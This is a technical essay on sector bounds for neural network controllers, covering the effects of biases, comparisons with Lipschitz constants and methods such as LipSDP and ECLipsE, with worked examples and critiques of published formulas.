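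A ReLU network with one nonnegative input and no biases is linear, so its slopes would be the same on every range. The trained controller's slopes change with the range, so it must use a curved activation function, probably tanh, which both papers use to illustrate the method.

For a second controller, also trained on data from a PID controller, Montazeri and Siami report the sector [−3, −2.44] for inputs in [0, 4.5]. The global formula's symmetric sector would have to extend at least from −2.44 to 2.44, which is nearly nine times as wide.

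These good results come from the easiest case, a single input and no biases, where no first-layer neuron can cross zero. Neurons in later layers still can, but this cannot have widened the second controller's sector much, since the sector is only 0.56 wide. The results therefore don't show how well the method works with several inputs, where it already has difficulty with the two-neuron network.

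### A smaller range does not always help

For a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the output. Any sector that holds on a small box with one corner at the origin therefore holds for all nonnegative inputs, because they can all be scaled down into the box, so shrinking the box toward the origin does not tighten the bound. The bound becomes tighter when the inputs are limited relative to each other. If z1 lies between 2 and 3 and z2 between 0 and 1, the first neuron in the example is always active, and both rows are [0, −2], which is exact.

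A tanh network behaves differently, because tanh is nearly linear close to zero. As the box shrinks toward the origin, the tightest sector narrows to a single row of the network's slopes at zero. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2026) reports the corresponding behaviour for Lipschitz constants, with upper bounds that approach the value given by the exact derivatives when the input region is small enough.

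The published sector recursion does not have this property if any neuron's range crosses zero, because its rule for such neurons depends only on the signs of the two ends of the range. Moving one end closer to zero therefore has no effect at that neuron until the end reaches zero. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that, for a different kind of linear bound, the same move can tighten the result before the end reaches zero.

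The local sector of Yin and colleagues suggests a remedy. Let s be the smallest value of φ(v)/v on the range, and suppose the largest is 1. Then φ(v) ≥ s·v for positive v and φ(v) ≥ v for negative v. Both cases fit into one inequality:

φ(v) ≥ s·v + (1 − s)·min(0, v).

The lower row can therefore be s·ℓ + (1 − s)·ℓ⁻, where ℓ⁻ keeps only the negative entries of ℓ. Similarly, the upper row can be s·u + (1 − s)·u⁺, where u⁺ keeps only the positive entries of u. As the range shrinks, s approaches 1 and the rows approach ℓ and u.

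The table applies both rules to the two-neuron network with tanh in place of ReLU. Both inputs run from 0 to r.

| r | Published rule, lower row | Published rule, upper row | Rule with s, lower row | Rule with s, upper row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [−2, −2] | [0.01, 0.01] | [−0.00, −2] | [0.01, −1.98] |
| 0.5 | [−2, −2] | [0.24, 0.24] | [−0.08, −2] | [0.24, −1.69] |
| 2 | [−2, −2] | [0.75, 0.75] | [−0.52, −2] | [0.75, −0.73] |

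The network's slopes at zero are 0 and −2. With the second rule, both rows approach [0, −2] as r decreases. With the published rule, the lower row stays the same, and the gap between the rows remains close to 2 in both entries even for very small inputs.

### Splitting the range into pieces

If a wide range gives a loose bound, one can divide it and compute a sector for each piece. For a single tanh neuron on [0.5, 2], the sector is [0.482, 0.924], whose slopes differ by 0.442. Splitting the range at v = 1 gives the sector [0.762, 0.924] on the first piece and [0.482, 0.762] on the second. Their differences, 0.163 and 0.280, add up to the original difference, apart from rounding. With k pieces, the average difference is therefore 1/k of the original.

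Limiting the inputs can tighten the bound much more when the allowed range excludes zero. For the network f(z) = 0.01·tanh(100·z), the sector's upper slope must be 1 on any interval that includes zero, but on the interval from 0.5 to 1 the sector is [0.01, 0.02].

With several inputs, the number of pieces becomes the main obstacle. Dividing each of p inputs into ten parts gives 10ᵖ boxes, which is 100 for two inputs and ten billion for ten. The recursion may be exact in many of these boxes. In the two-neuron ReLU network with both inputs between 0 and 1, the first neuron crosses zero only in the ten boxes on the diagonal, and the recursion is exact in the other 90. On the diagonal, however, using smaller boxes does not tighten the bound from the published rule. In the box where both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, the first neuron's output is at most 0.1, but the rule still allows it to be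 as large as z1 + z2, which is about 2.

Splitting only where a neuron switches takes less computation. Dividing the example along the line z1 = z2 leaves two regions, and f is linear on each. With many crossing neurons, this method also takes a lot of computation, because each ReLU can be on or off, so N of them allow up to 2^N combinations. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) therefore relates the worst-case computation needed for exact verification to the number of neurons whose linear bounds are not exact on their range.

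One can also combine the two kinds of splitting. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) divides the input domain into cells and runs interval bound propagation in each. It introduces an on/off variable only for neurons that cross zero within the cell, so smaller cells need fewer of these variables, but there are more cells to check.

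Splitting produces many sectors, which must be merged for a stability test that accepts only one pair of matrices. The simplest way to merge them is to take the minimum of each entry across all lower rows and the maximum of each entry across all upper rows. For the two halves of the example, this gives the tight upper row [0, −1] but the loose lower row [−1, −2].

On pieces away from the origin, the recursion can give correct limits that do not form a sector until they are adjusted. An example is f(z) = tanh(z1 − 0.5·z2), with z1 between 1 and 2 and z2 between 0 and 1. The pre-activation lies between 0.5 and 2, so the recursion gives the lower row [0.482, −0.241] and the upper row [0.924, −0.462]. Both limits are correct on this box, but the second entry of the lower row is larger than that of the upper row. This violates the condition Σ1 ≤ Σ2, so the pair is not a sector in the sense of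 Montazeri and Siami. Raising the second entry of the upper row to −0.241 restores the order, and the upper limit remains valid because z2 is never negative.

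## What happens when the network has biases?

The sectors computed so far are for networks without biases. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami leave biased networks to future work, as do Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues in their paper on local stability. In the paper on robust stability, Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues write that one can drop the no-bias condition "with minor modifications to the notation". Whether that is true depends mainly on f(0), the network's output when every input is zero.

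### A nonzero output at zero

A network with f(0) ≠ 0 violates every sector at z = 0, and excluding that point does not help. For example, adding an output bias of 0.1 to the two-neuron network gives f(z) = 0.1 − z2 − min(z1, z2). At the input (0.01, 0.01) the output is 0.08, so the two entries of an upper row must add up to at least 8. At (0.001, 0.001) they must add up to at least 98, and this minimum keeps growing as the input shrinks.

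A missing sector is little help in judging whether a feedback loop is stable. For example, if a system's state x becomes 1.5·x + u at each step and the controller is u = −1.5·x + 0.01, the state reaches 0.01 after one step and stays there. The loop is stable, but the bias has moved its resting point away from the origin, so the controller has no sector there.

### Hidden biases that cancel at zero

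The definition of a sector restricts only f(0), so a network can have large biases in its hidden layer if they cancel at the output. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, use such a network to control the same system when u must stay between −1 and 1:

u = 1 − max(0, 1.5·x + 1) + max(0, 1.5·x − 1).

The hidden biases are 1 and −1 and the output bias is 1. At x = 0 the output is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For positive x the output is −1.5·x until it reaches −1, where it stays. The exact sector for all nonnegative x is therefore [−1.5, 0].

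The biases make this controller better. For starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1, Calafiore and El Ghaoui compute an expected sum of squared states of 0.361, and they prove that no linear controller within the input limits gets below 0.417. The same lower bound applies to ReLU networks without biases, because they are linear on each side of zero. The input limit keeps their slope on each side at 1 or less, so at least half of the starting deviation remains after the first step.

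The formula for Γ gives a bound of ±3 for this controller. The bound is valid, but the layer-by-layer proof no longer establishes it. Each hidden neuron's output is at most 1.5·|x| + 1 in magnitude, so the proof gives only |u| ≤ 3·|x| + 3. The constant 3 remains because taking absolute values prevents the biases from cancelling.

Comparing two inputs z and z′ removes the constant. Their first-layer pre-activations are W₁z + b₁ and W₁z′ + b₁, and b₁ drops out of the difference. Let s be the steepest slope, in magnitude, between any two points on the graph of φ. Repeating the step through all n hidden layers gives

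|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ sⁿ · |Wₙ₊₁| ⋯ |W₁| · |z − z′|.

If f(0) = 0, setting z′ = 0 turns this into a bound on f(z). For ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh, s equals the sector constant c = 1, and the bound is exactly Γ|z|. The claim about minor modifications is therefore correct for these activations when f(0) = 0, although the proof has to change as well as the notation.

For other activation functions, hidden biases can make the formula false. The ratio of SiLU's output to its input never exceeds 1, so c = 1, but its steepest slope, s, is about 1.10. The network f(z) = SiLU(z + 2) − SiLU(2) is zero at z = 0, and the formula gives Γ = 1. That would limit |f(1)| to 1, but f(1) is about 1.096. Replacing c with s gives a valid bound.

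### Measuring deviations from a resting point

A controller often has to hold a system somewhere other than zero. The water level in a tank, for instance, may have a target of two metres. If z* is the network's input at the resting point, the function

g(d) = f(z* + d) − f(z*)

describes how the output responds to a deviation d. It is zero at d = 0 whatever the biases are, which is why Montazeri and Siami can allow this shift in place of zero biases.

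The shift removes the constant, but it also allows negative inputs. For example, a water level is never negative, but its deviation from a target is negative when the level is below that target. Only a linear g could have a sector for deviations of both signs. The stability theorems of Montazeri and Siami assume nonnegative values, so after the shift they cover only states at or above the resting point in every entry. One could compute a separate sector for each combination of signs, but p inputs have 2ᵖ combinations.

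The bound on differences from the previous part still works, because it uses |d|, so d can have either sign. It relies on slopes between pairs of points on the activation function's graph. Slopes measured from the origin are not enough, because a bias moves the neuron's resting point away from the origin. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) therefore compares each neuron's input with its steady-state value and calls the restriction on slopes an incremental sector condition.

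Calafiore and El Ghaoui apply this condition to implicit networks, in which neurons can feed one another in loops. The hidden vector η solves the equation η = φ(Wη + Uy + b) for a measurement y, and the output is u = Ky + Vη + d, where d is now the output bias. If the loops are weak enough for this equation to have a unique solution, two outputs satisfy

|u₁ − u₂| ≤ (|K| + |V|(I − |W|)⁻¹|U|) · |y₁ − y₂|

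for activation functions with slopes between −1 and 1. An ordinary feedforward network is the case without loops. There K is zero and the matrix in brackets reduces to |Wₙ₊₁| ⋯ |W₁|, which is Γ for c = 1.

The stability certificate also handles biases by subtracting the equations of the feedback loop at its resting point from the equations at any other moment. Both biases, b and d, cancel, and the deviations satisfy the same matrix inequality that Calafiore and El Ghaoui use for a network without biases. Since the inequality doesn't contain b or d, a single solution proves stability for every choice of biases that leaves the loop with a resting point, although the biases still determine where that point is.

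A similar result holds for the systems with nonnegative states that Montazeri Hedesh and Siami study. In *A linear dissipativity approach to incremental input-to-state stability*, Piengeon and Guiver (2024) consider a plant with state matrix A, input matrix B and output matrix C. B and C must have no negative entries, and A must be Metzler, meaning its off-diagonal entries are nonnegative. The feedback must satisfy |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ Δ|z − z′| for some nonnegative matrix Δ, but f(0) need not be zero. If A + BΔC is also Hurwitz, meaning all its eigenvalues have negative real part, any two trajectories approach each other exponentially, whatever the signs of the states.

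For ReLU and tanh networks we can take Δ = Γ. The global test of Montazeri Hedesh and Siami requires A − BΓC to be Metzler and A + BΓC to be Hurwitz. Any system that passes it also meets the conditions of Piengeon and Guiver, because adding the nonnegative matrix BΓC to a Metzler matrix leaves it Metzler. The published tanh controller with two inputs passes. With arbitrary biases added, the system would still settle at a single resting point, though usually not at zero, so this stability result did not need the restriction to zero biases.

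When the plant is unstable without control, a bound on the slopes between all pairs of points can fail to prove stability. For the saturating controller with x between 0 and 1, the slopes measured from the origin lie between −1.5 and −1, and any linear controller in that range stabilizes the plant. The slopes between pairs of points reach 0, because the output is constant once it has saturated, and a slope of 0 is the same as no control. For example, states that start at 0.8 and 1.0 move to 0.2 and 0.5, so the distance between them grows from 0.2 to 0.3 before both reach zero at the next step.

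It can help to fix one point of each pair at the resting point. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) defines its incremental constraints for pairs drawn from two separate sets, and one set could contain only the resting point. In that case, the slopes are again measured from a single point, but the proof covers only convergence to that point.

### Turning a bias into a slope

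Montazeri and Siami also propose a method that keeps the ordered form Σ1 z ≤ f(z) ≤ Σ2 z. They keep the inputs away from zero and replace each bias with a multiple of the input. With a single input z between a₁ and a₂, where a₁ > 0, a positive bias b satisfies

(b/a₂)·z ≤ b ≤ (b/a₁)·z,

because z/a₂ is at most 1 and z/a₁ is at least 1. For a negative bias, the two slopes change places. The method adds these slopes to the lower and upper slope matrices of each layer, and the recursion for local sectors then continues as before.

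The slope b/a₁ grows without limit as a₁ approaches zero. With b = 1, it is 10 for a₁ = 0.1 and 1,000 for a₁ = 0.001. No smaller slope would work for the bias alone, since the line has to reach b at the smallest input. But for a whole network, the method can give a much looser bound than necessary, because it replaces every bias separately and cannot account for biases that cancel each other.

The saturating controller shows how much. For x between a₁ and 0.5, its second neuron is inactive, and the output is 1 − (1.5·x + 1) = −1.5·x. The method replaces the two biases of 1 with separate ranges of slopes and obtains:

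| Smallest input a₁ | Lower slope | Upper slope | Exact slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | −9.5 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.01 | −99.5 | 96.5 | −1.5 |

The bound from differences, ±3, holds all the way down to zero.

This growth is a problem because the method is meant to prove stability. As a stable system approaches its resting point, the network's inputs eventually fall below any positive a₁. Montazeri and Siami's theorems for systems with delays require a sector on a set that includes the origin, where a₁ = 0 and the formula divides by zero. The method can still bound the output while the inputs remain large, but it cannot prove convergence to zero.

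### The printed formula with two inputs

For a network with several inputs, Montazeri and Siami define a₁ as the smallest lower limit of any input and a₂ as the largest upper limit. They exclude only the zero vector from the box, which does not ensure that a₁ is nonzero. For example, a box that contains (0, 1) but not the zero vector can have a₁ = 0.

Their formula also assigns a single number, b/a₂ or b/a₁, to a whole row of the slope matrix. Suppose every entry of the row has this value. With two inputs between 1 and 2 and b = 1, the lower row is [0.5, 0.5]. At the input (2, 2) it gives

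0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 2 = 2,

which is above the bias of 1 that it should lie under. The lower limit is correct only at the corner (1, 1). A ReLU neuron that computes z1 + z2 + 1 would receive the lower row [1.5, 1.5], which gives 6 at (2, 2), where the neuron's output is 5.

The error arises because the formula adds up n inputs but divides by the size of only one. For n inputs, the divisors should be n·a₂ and n·a₁. In the example, the lower row then becomes [0.25, 0.25] and gives exactly 1 at (2, 2), while the upper row becomes [0.5, 0.5] and gives exactly 1 at (1, 1). The printed upper row, [1, 1], is valid but twice as large as necessary. For a negative bias, the printed upper row fails instead. The formula would also be valid if only one entry of each row had the printed value and the others were zero, but the paper does not say this.

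The printed formula is correct when the network has one input (n = 1). The paper's controller has one input and no biases, so neither this error nor the growth near zero affects its sector.

### Ordinary trained networks

Most trained networks have biases, and ordinary training does not force f(0) to be exactly zero. Even a network that closely imitates a controller with zero output at rest will usually produce a small nonzero constant there. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) examines the region around the resting point in which a controller reduces to a matrix times the state plus a constant. It requires the constant to be zero and the matrix to match a stabilizing linear controller for convergence to that point, and notes that neural networks do not generally meet these requirements.

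Control researchers often avoid the problem by training without biases. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) does so to keep the controller from shifting the resting point. Yin and colleagues' theorem allows biases and nonzero resting points, but they also left biases out when they trained their inverted pendulum controller, which has two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. A tanh network without biases always responds to opposite inputs with opposite outputs, so it cannot learn to correct a deviation more strongly in one direction than in the other.

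A simple way to correct a network that already has biases is to subtract f(0) from the output bias. This shifts every output by the same amount and leaves all slopes unchanged, but it changes the controller, so it is suitable only if f(0) is an unwanted training error. If the constant is intentional, for example because a pump must keep running to hold the water level, the bound should apply to deviations from the resting point instead.

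Once f(0) = 0, the recursion for local sectors can also give a narrow sector without dividing by the smallest input. It does this by tracking how far each neuron moves from its value at zero input, using an offset sector for each activation function. In the saturating controller with x between 0 and 1, the first neuron's output rises by exactly 1.5·x and the second's by between 0 and 0.5·x. The controller subtracts the first output and adds the second, so its local sector is [−1.5, −1]. This sector is exact and is valid at the origin too.

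## How does a sector bound differ from a Lipschitz constant?

A sector bound limits how far an output can be from zero, given the input, while a Lipschitz constant limits how far apart two outputs can be, given the distance between their inputs. If f(0) = 0, a Lipschitz constant also relates output to input, because comparing an input u with zero turns the Lipschitz inequality into ‖f(u)‖ ≤ L·‖u‖. With one input and one output, this puts f in the sector [−L, L]. The contrast is therefore smaller than Montazeri Hedesh and Siami suggest when they write that sector bounds, in contrast to Lipschitz constants, relate the output directly to the input.

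### The implication runs in one direction

With several inputs, a Lipschitz constant L still gives a sector. The Euclidean norm of a nonnegative vector is at most the sum of its entries, so every output lies between −L and L times that sum. The rows of the sector are therefore ±[L, …, L], which leave out the sign of the output and the influence of each input. For example, f(z) = −2·z1 + 0.1·z2 has the exact sector row [−2, 0.1] on both sides. Its Lipschitz constant is about 2.00, and the resulting sector ±[2.00, 2.00] does not show that the output falls as z1 rises or that z2 has little effect.

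A sector does not give a Lipschitz constant in return. Consider

f(x) = 10·max(0, x − 1) − 10·max(0, x − 1.1).

Suppose a small ReLU network f outputs 0 up to x = 1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1.1 and stays there. The ratio f(x)/x is largest at x = 1.1, where it is 1/1.1, so f lies in the sector [0, 0.91]. Its Lipschitz constant is 10. If the step still started at x = 1 and rose to the same height with a steeper slope k, the Lipschitz constant would be k, but the network would lie in the sector [0, 1] no matter how large k was.

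The two numbers differ because f(x)/x is the average slope between 0 and x, while the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere. In the example, the slope is 10 on only a tenth of a unit. The same holds with several inputs. The Jacobian J(z) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at z, and if f(0) = 0, then f(z) equals the average of J along the line from 0 to z, multiplied by z. Any two matrices that bound every entry of the Jacobian from below and above therefore form a sector, but the tightest sector can be narrower because of the averaging.

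A function can also have a Lipschitz constant but no sector bound. Examples are the sigmoid and any ReLU or tanh network with f(0) ≠ 0.

On a range that excludes zero, a local Lipschitz constant need not give a local sector, even when f(0) = 0. Between 0.5 and 2, the slope of tanh runs from 0.071 to 0.786, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.786, but the ratio tanh(v)/v reaches 0.924. The ratio is larger because it is the average slope from 0 to v, which includes the steep part below 0.5.

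### What each bound can certify

Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. A guarantee against such changes has to compare the original image with the altered one, neither of which is zero. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) starts from the simplest guarantee of this kind. If L is a Lipschitz constant of a single output f, then within a distance ε of any point x, the output stays between f(x) − Lε and f(x) + Lε, a range that shrinks with ε.

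A sector gives a similarly narrow range only near the origin. For the step function, the sector [0, 0.91] allows any output from 0 to 0.91 at x = 1 and from 0 to 1 at x = 1.1. The sector alone does not rule out a jump of 0.9 in the output when x changes by a millionth.

For a classifier, the Lipschitz constant leads to a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. The network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let m be the margin, the difference between the highest score and the second highest. If the input changes by a vector of Euclidean length r, the vector of score changes has length at most L·r. Two entries of such a vector can differ by at most √2·L·r, which happens when one is L·r/√2, the other is −L·r/√2 and the rest are zero. The leading class therefore keeps its lead over every other class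 as long as √2·L·r < m, or

r < m / (√2·L).

With a margin of 4 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 20, the certified radius is 0.14. Halving L doubles the radius, so a looser constant weakens the guarantee.

Xu and Sivaranjani applied this formula to a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, which recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch the Euclidean length of a vector. The product of the spectral norms of the network's weight matrices, a simple Lipschitz bound, is 236.4, which certifies a radius of only 0.03 for a margin of 10. With constants computed separately around each test image, the average certified radius was 6.14 times as large. Such a local constant holds only within some distance ε of the image, so it cannot certify a radius larger than ε, even if the formula gives one.

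A sector bound can guarantee the direction of the output, which a Lipschitz constant cannot do. If a controller with one nonnegative input lies in the sector [−1.5, −1], its output always opposes the input and is at least as large in magnitude. A Lipschitz constant of 1.5 also allows a controller whose output is zero or has the same sign as the input. This difference matters for stability proofs when the plant is unstable without control.

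A sector can be moved to another point by measuring deviations from it, as with a controller's resting point. Around a particular image, a sector of this kind would certify robustness for that image. If the same two slopes work around every point, they bound the slope between any two inputs:

α ≤ (φ(u) − φ(v)) / (u − v) ≤ β, for all u ≠ v.

Luo and colleagues call a function with this property slope-restricted on [α, β]. This is a stronger condition than a sector bound through the origin and, unlike a Lipschitz constant, it keeps information about the slope's sign.

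### When the sector formula also limits the slopes

The global formula for Γ gives more than its theorem states. For ReLU and tanh, comparing two inputs gave |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ Γ|z − z′|, with or without biases. If z and z′ differ in only one entry, dividing by that difference limits the slope with respect to that input, so

|J(z)| ≤ Γ.

So Γ also bounds the Jacobian entrywise, meaning that no partial derivative exceeds the corresponding entry of Γ in magnitude. Averaging the Jacobian along the line from the origin to the input recovers the sector. For ReLU and tanh, the global sector of Montazeri Hedesh and Siami therefore adds no information to this Jacobian bound.

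Because of this equivalence, one can use the spectral norm of Γ as a Lipschitz constant in the formula for the certified radius. This is not possible for sectors in general.

The sector and Jacobian bounds differ for activation functions whose steepest slope exceeds their largest ratio φ(v)/v. One example is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that equals v·Φ(v), where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. Its ratio of output to input is Φ(v), which lies between 0 and 1, so c = 1. But its slope rises to about 1.13 at v = √2, because v and Φ(v) both grow there. For a network with n hidden layers and no biases, the sector formula uses the factor 1ⁿ = 1, while the Jacobian bound uses 1.13ⁿ. The Jacobian bound is therefore 1.44 times as large for three hidden layers and 3.4 times as large for ten.

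Some networks reach this difference exactly. One example is a chain of n GELU neurons with weights of 1 at both ends and 1/Φ(√2), about 1.085, between consecutive neurons. At the input √2, every pre-activation is √2, where GELU is steepest, so the slope of the whole chain is 1.13ⁿ times Γ. The sector ±Γ is still valid, but Γ is too small to be a Lipschitz constant.

### Testing the claim that sector bounds are tighter

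Montazeri Hedesh and Siami write that a Lipschitz constant "may even exceed the sector bound". The step function is an example of this for exact values. As their own evidence, they compare computed bounds, with the two-entry rows of Γ on one side and a single number, the product of the weight matrices' norms, on the other. The comparison becomes fair once each row is also converted into a Lipschitz constant.

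For a network with one output, the Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures a change in the input. With Euclidean distance, it is the largest Euclidean norm of the gradient. With the largest change in any single input, it is the largest sum of absolute slopes. Sharifi and Fazlyab state the general rule, which pairs each norm on the inputs with its dual norm on the gradient.

| Network | Row of Γ | Euclidean norm of the row | Sum of its entries | Published product of norms |
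|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/10/1 | [2.65, 1.61] | 3.10 | 4.26 | 5.83 |
| 10/15/15/1 | [2.75, 1.47] | 3.12 | 4.22 | 6.45 |

The paper does not specify the norm used in the last column, but Γ gives the smaller constant with either measure. With Euclidean norms, it is smaller by a factor of about 1.9 for the first network and 2.1 for the second. The paper's stability calculation suggests that the second network's row is smaller, which would increase the second factor.

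The two-neuron network from the earlier sections gives the opposite result. Its weight matrices, [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and [1, −1], both have spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. This is the exact Lipschitz constant, because the output changes by −2 per unit of z2 wherever z1 exceeds z2 and both inputs are positive. The row Γ = [2, 2] has a larger norm, 2.83. The Lipschitz constant also gives tighter limits on the output itself. It gives |f(z)| ≤ 2·‖z‖, while Γ gives |f(z)| ≤ 2·(z1 + z2), which is never smaller for nonnegative inputs. At (1, 1), where the output is −2, the two limits are 2.83 and 4. The tightest sectors allow only −2 to −1 there, so the looseness comes from the formula for Γ rather than from sector bounds in general.

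Γ does worse here because taking the absolute values of a matrix's entries can increase its spectral norm. Pintore and Després illustrate this with the transpose of the first weight matrix above, whose spectral norm rises from √2 to 2. The spectral norm of a d × d matrix can grow by a factor of up to √d, and this can happen at every layer. For the eight rotations that make a full turn, the product of spectral norms gives the exact value, 1, while the spectral norm of Γ is 16.

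### A norm for which the formula never loses

With the infinity norm, the order is fixed. The infinity norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, so a matrix A and its absolute value |A| have the same infinity norm. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and therefore

‖ |Wₙ₊₁| ⋯ |W₁| ‖∞ ≤ ‖ |Wₙ₊₁| ‖∞ ⋯ ‖ |W₁| ‖∞ = ‖Wₙ₊₁‖∞ ⋯ ‖W₁‖∞.

Multiplying both ends by cⁿ shows that the largest row sum of Γ never exceeds the product of infinity norms with the same activation factor. Pintore and Després prove this inequality for activation slopes between 0 and 1, along with its counterpart for column sums. In the two-neuron network, both sides equal 4, but the exact Lipschitz constant for this norm is 2.

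Rescaling shows why Γ can be much better than the product of spectral norms. If we divide a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function. Every path through the neuron keeps the same product of weights, so Γ does not change. The product of norms does change, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that suitable rescaling can make it arbitrarily large for any ReLU network.

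Rescaling can also reduce the product. One method is to work layer by layer from the first hidden layer, dividing each neuron's incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. Neurons whose incoming weights are all zero can be left out. Every hidden weight matrix then has infinity norm 1, so the product equals the norm of the last matrix, which is the largest row sum of Γ. No rescaling can make the product lower, because rescaling doesn't change Γ. For infinity norms, Γ therefore gives the best result that rescaling can achieve, without a search for the factors.

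For spectral norms, finding good factors requires solving an optimisation problem. Kuang and colleagues did this for a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer. The product of spectral norms was 26.78, and rescaling reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a much more elaborate method by Xu and Sivaranjani, gave 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling alone achieved a little over half of that improvement in about a tenth of the time.

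Pintore and Després also improve on Γ by keeping some of the signs. A slope between 0 and 1 can be written as ½·(1 + ζ), with ζ between −1 and 1. With one hidden layer, the Jacobian is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. Writing each slope in this form gives

J = ½·W₂W₁ + ½·W₂ZW₁,

where Z is a diagonal matrix of the values ζ. The first term is fixed and keeps all its signs, so only the second needs absolute values. In the two-neuron network, W₂W₁ = [0, −2] and |W₂|·|W₁| = [2, 2]. The Jacobian therefore lies between [−1, −2] and [1, 0], and these are the exact limits of both partial derivatives. Since f(0) = 0, the two rows are also a sector, considerably narrower than ±[2, 2]. The drawback is that n hidden layers give 2ⁿ terms. Pintore and Després add up the norms of these terms to get a Lipschitz bound that is never larger than the one from Γ, for the infinity norm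 and for column sums.

### Semidefinite programming

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, and exact methods, such as branch-and-bound searches over which neurons are active, can take exponentially long. The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound that is quick to compute, but Kuang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it was too large by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰.

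The best-known compromise is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It combines the slope restrictions of all neurons in one semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. A network with one input and two neurons shows how this works:

f(x) = φ(3x + b₁) − φ(2x + b₂), with slopes of φ between 0 and 1.

Let two inputs differ by d, and let y₁ and y₂ be the resulting differences in the outputs of the two neurons. The biases cancel in these differences. Since y₁ lies between 0 and 3d, the product y₁·(3d − y₁) cannot be negative, and for the same reason y₂·(2d − y₂) cannot be negative. Expanding the terms confirms that

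9d² − (y₁ − y₂)² = 2·y₁(3d − y₁) + 3·y₂(2d − y₂) + (3d − y₁ − y₂)² + y₂².

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so |y₁ − y₂| ≤ 3·|d|, and 3 is a Lipschitz constant. The proof depends on choosing the multipliers 2 and 3 correctly. LipSDP searches for the multipliers, one per neuron, that prove the smallest constant.

Kuang and colleagues use a similar example to explain why monotone activation functions help. If the slopes could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the effects of the two neurons might add up, and the constant would be 3 + 2 = 5. Γ is also 5, because it depends only on magnitudes. When all slopes are nonnegative, the second neuron can only reduce the effect of the first.

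| Method | Lipschitz bound for the example |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 5.10 |
| Γ | 5 |
| Formula of Sharifi and Fazlyab | 3.05 |
| Split of Pintore and Després | 3 |
| LipSDP | 3 |

The third row comes from a method that takes less computation than LipSDP. Sharifi and Fazlyab consider LipSDP feasible only for networks of moderate size, so they subtract a linear function from each activation function and bound the two parts separately with spectral norms. The table uses ½·v as the linear function. For slopes between 0 and 1, this split matches that of Pintore and Després, who use a different norm.

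The original version of LipSDP also allowed multipliers that link pairs of neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only one multiplier per neuron, because other researchers had found counterexamples to the linked version. Bounds from older code that uses the linked version may therefore not be valid.

Even the correct version can be loose because it does not use the biases. If φ is ReLU and both biases are zero, the example is f(x) = x for positive x and 0 for negative x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP still gives 3, since some other choice of biases would make the first neuron active and leave the second inactive. The recursion for local sectors is exact here and gives [1, 1] for positive inputs. Kuang and colleagues construct ReLU and tanh networks with one hidden layer in which changing only the biases raises the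 true Lipschitz constant from zero to a value proportional to the number of neurons. A method that ignores biases has to return the largest of these values whatever the biases are.

### Deep networks and small input regions

LipSDP becomes slow for deep networks because its matrix contains every neuron at once. Cutting the network into shorter pieces and multiplying their Lipschitz constants is faster but ignores how the pieces interact. Xu and Sivaranjani instead solve one small problem per layer and pass the accumulated information to the next layer as a matrix, so the running time grows in proportion to depth. A variant replaces each small problem with an explicit formula, which takes almost no time to compute but gives looser bounds.

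Their 2026 version also uses the input region. At each layer, it combines the neuron's value at the centre of the region with a Lipschitz bound for that neuron to get a range for the pre-activation, which limits the activation function's slope. For example, a tanh neuron whose pre-activation stays between 0.5 and 2 has slopes between 0.071 and 0.786 instead of 0 and 1. The recursion for local sectors is similar, but it narrows the ratio φ(v)/v instead of the slope φ′(v).

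Xu and Sivaranjani's explicit formula for tanh is wrong when the range crosses zero. It uses the slope at the endpoint closer to zero, so for a range from −1 to 2 it gives a largest slope of 0.42, when the largest slope is actually 1, at zero. Their general definition, which takes the largest slope anywhere on the range, is correct, and their experiments use other activation functions.

The tests used randomly generated networks with 30 to 70 layers and 60 to 120 neurons per layer, with a limit of one hour per bound. To finish in time, LipSDP had to be split into ten-layer pieces. For a network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, the most accurate local variant gave a bound more than 10⁷ times smaller than the bound from LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron. Much of this difference probably comes from the inputs each bound covers rather than from the method. The local bound covers only inputs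 within a distance of 1 from a chosen point, where the function happened to be nearly flat, while the LipSDP bound covers all inputs.

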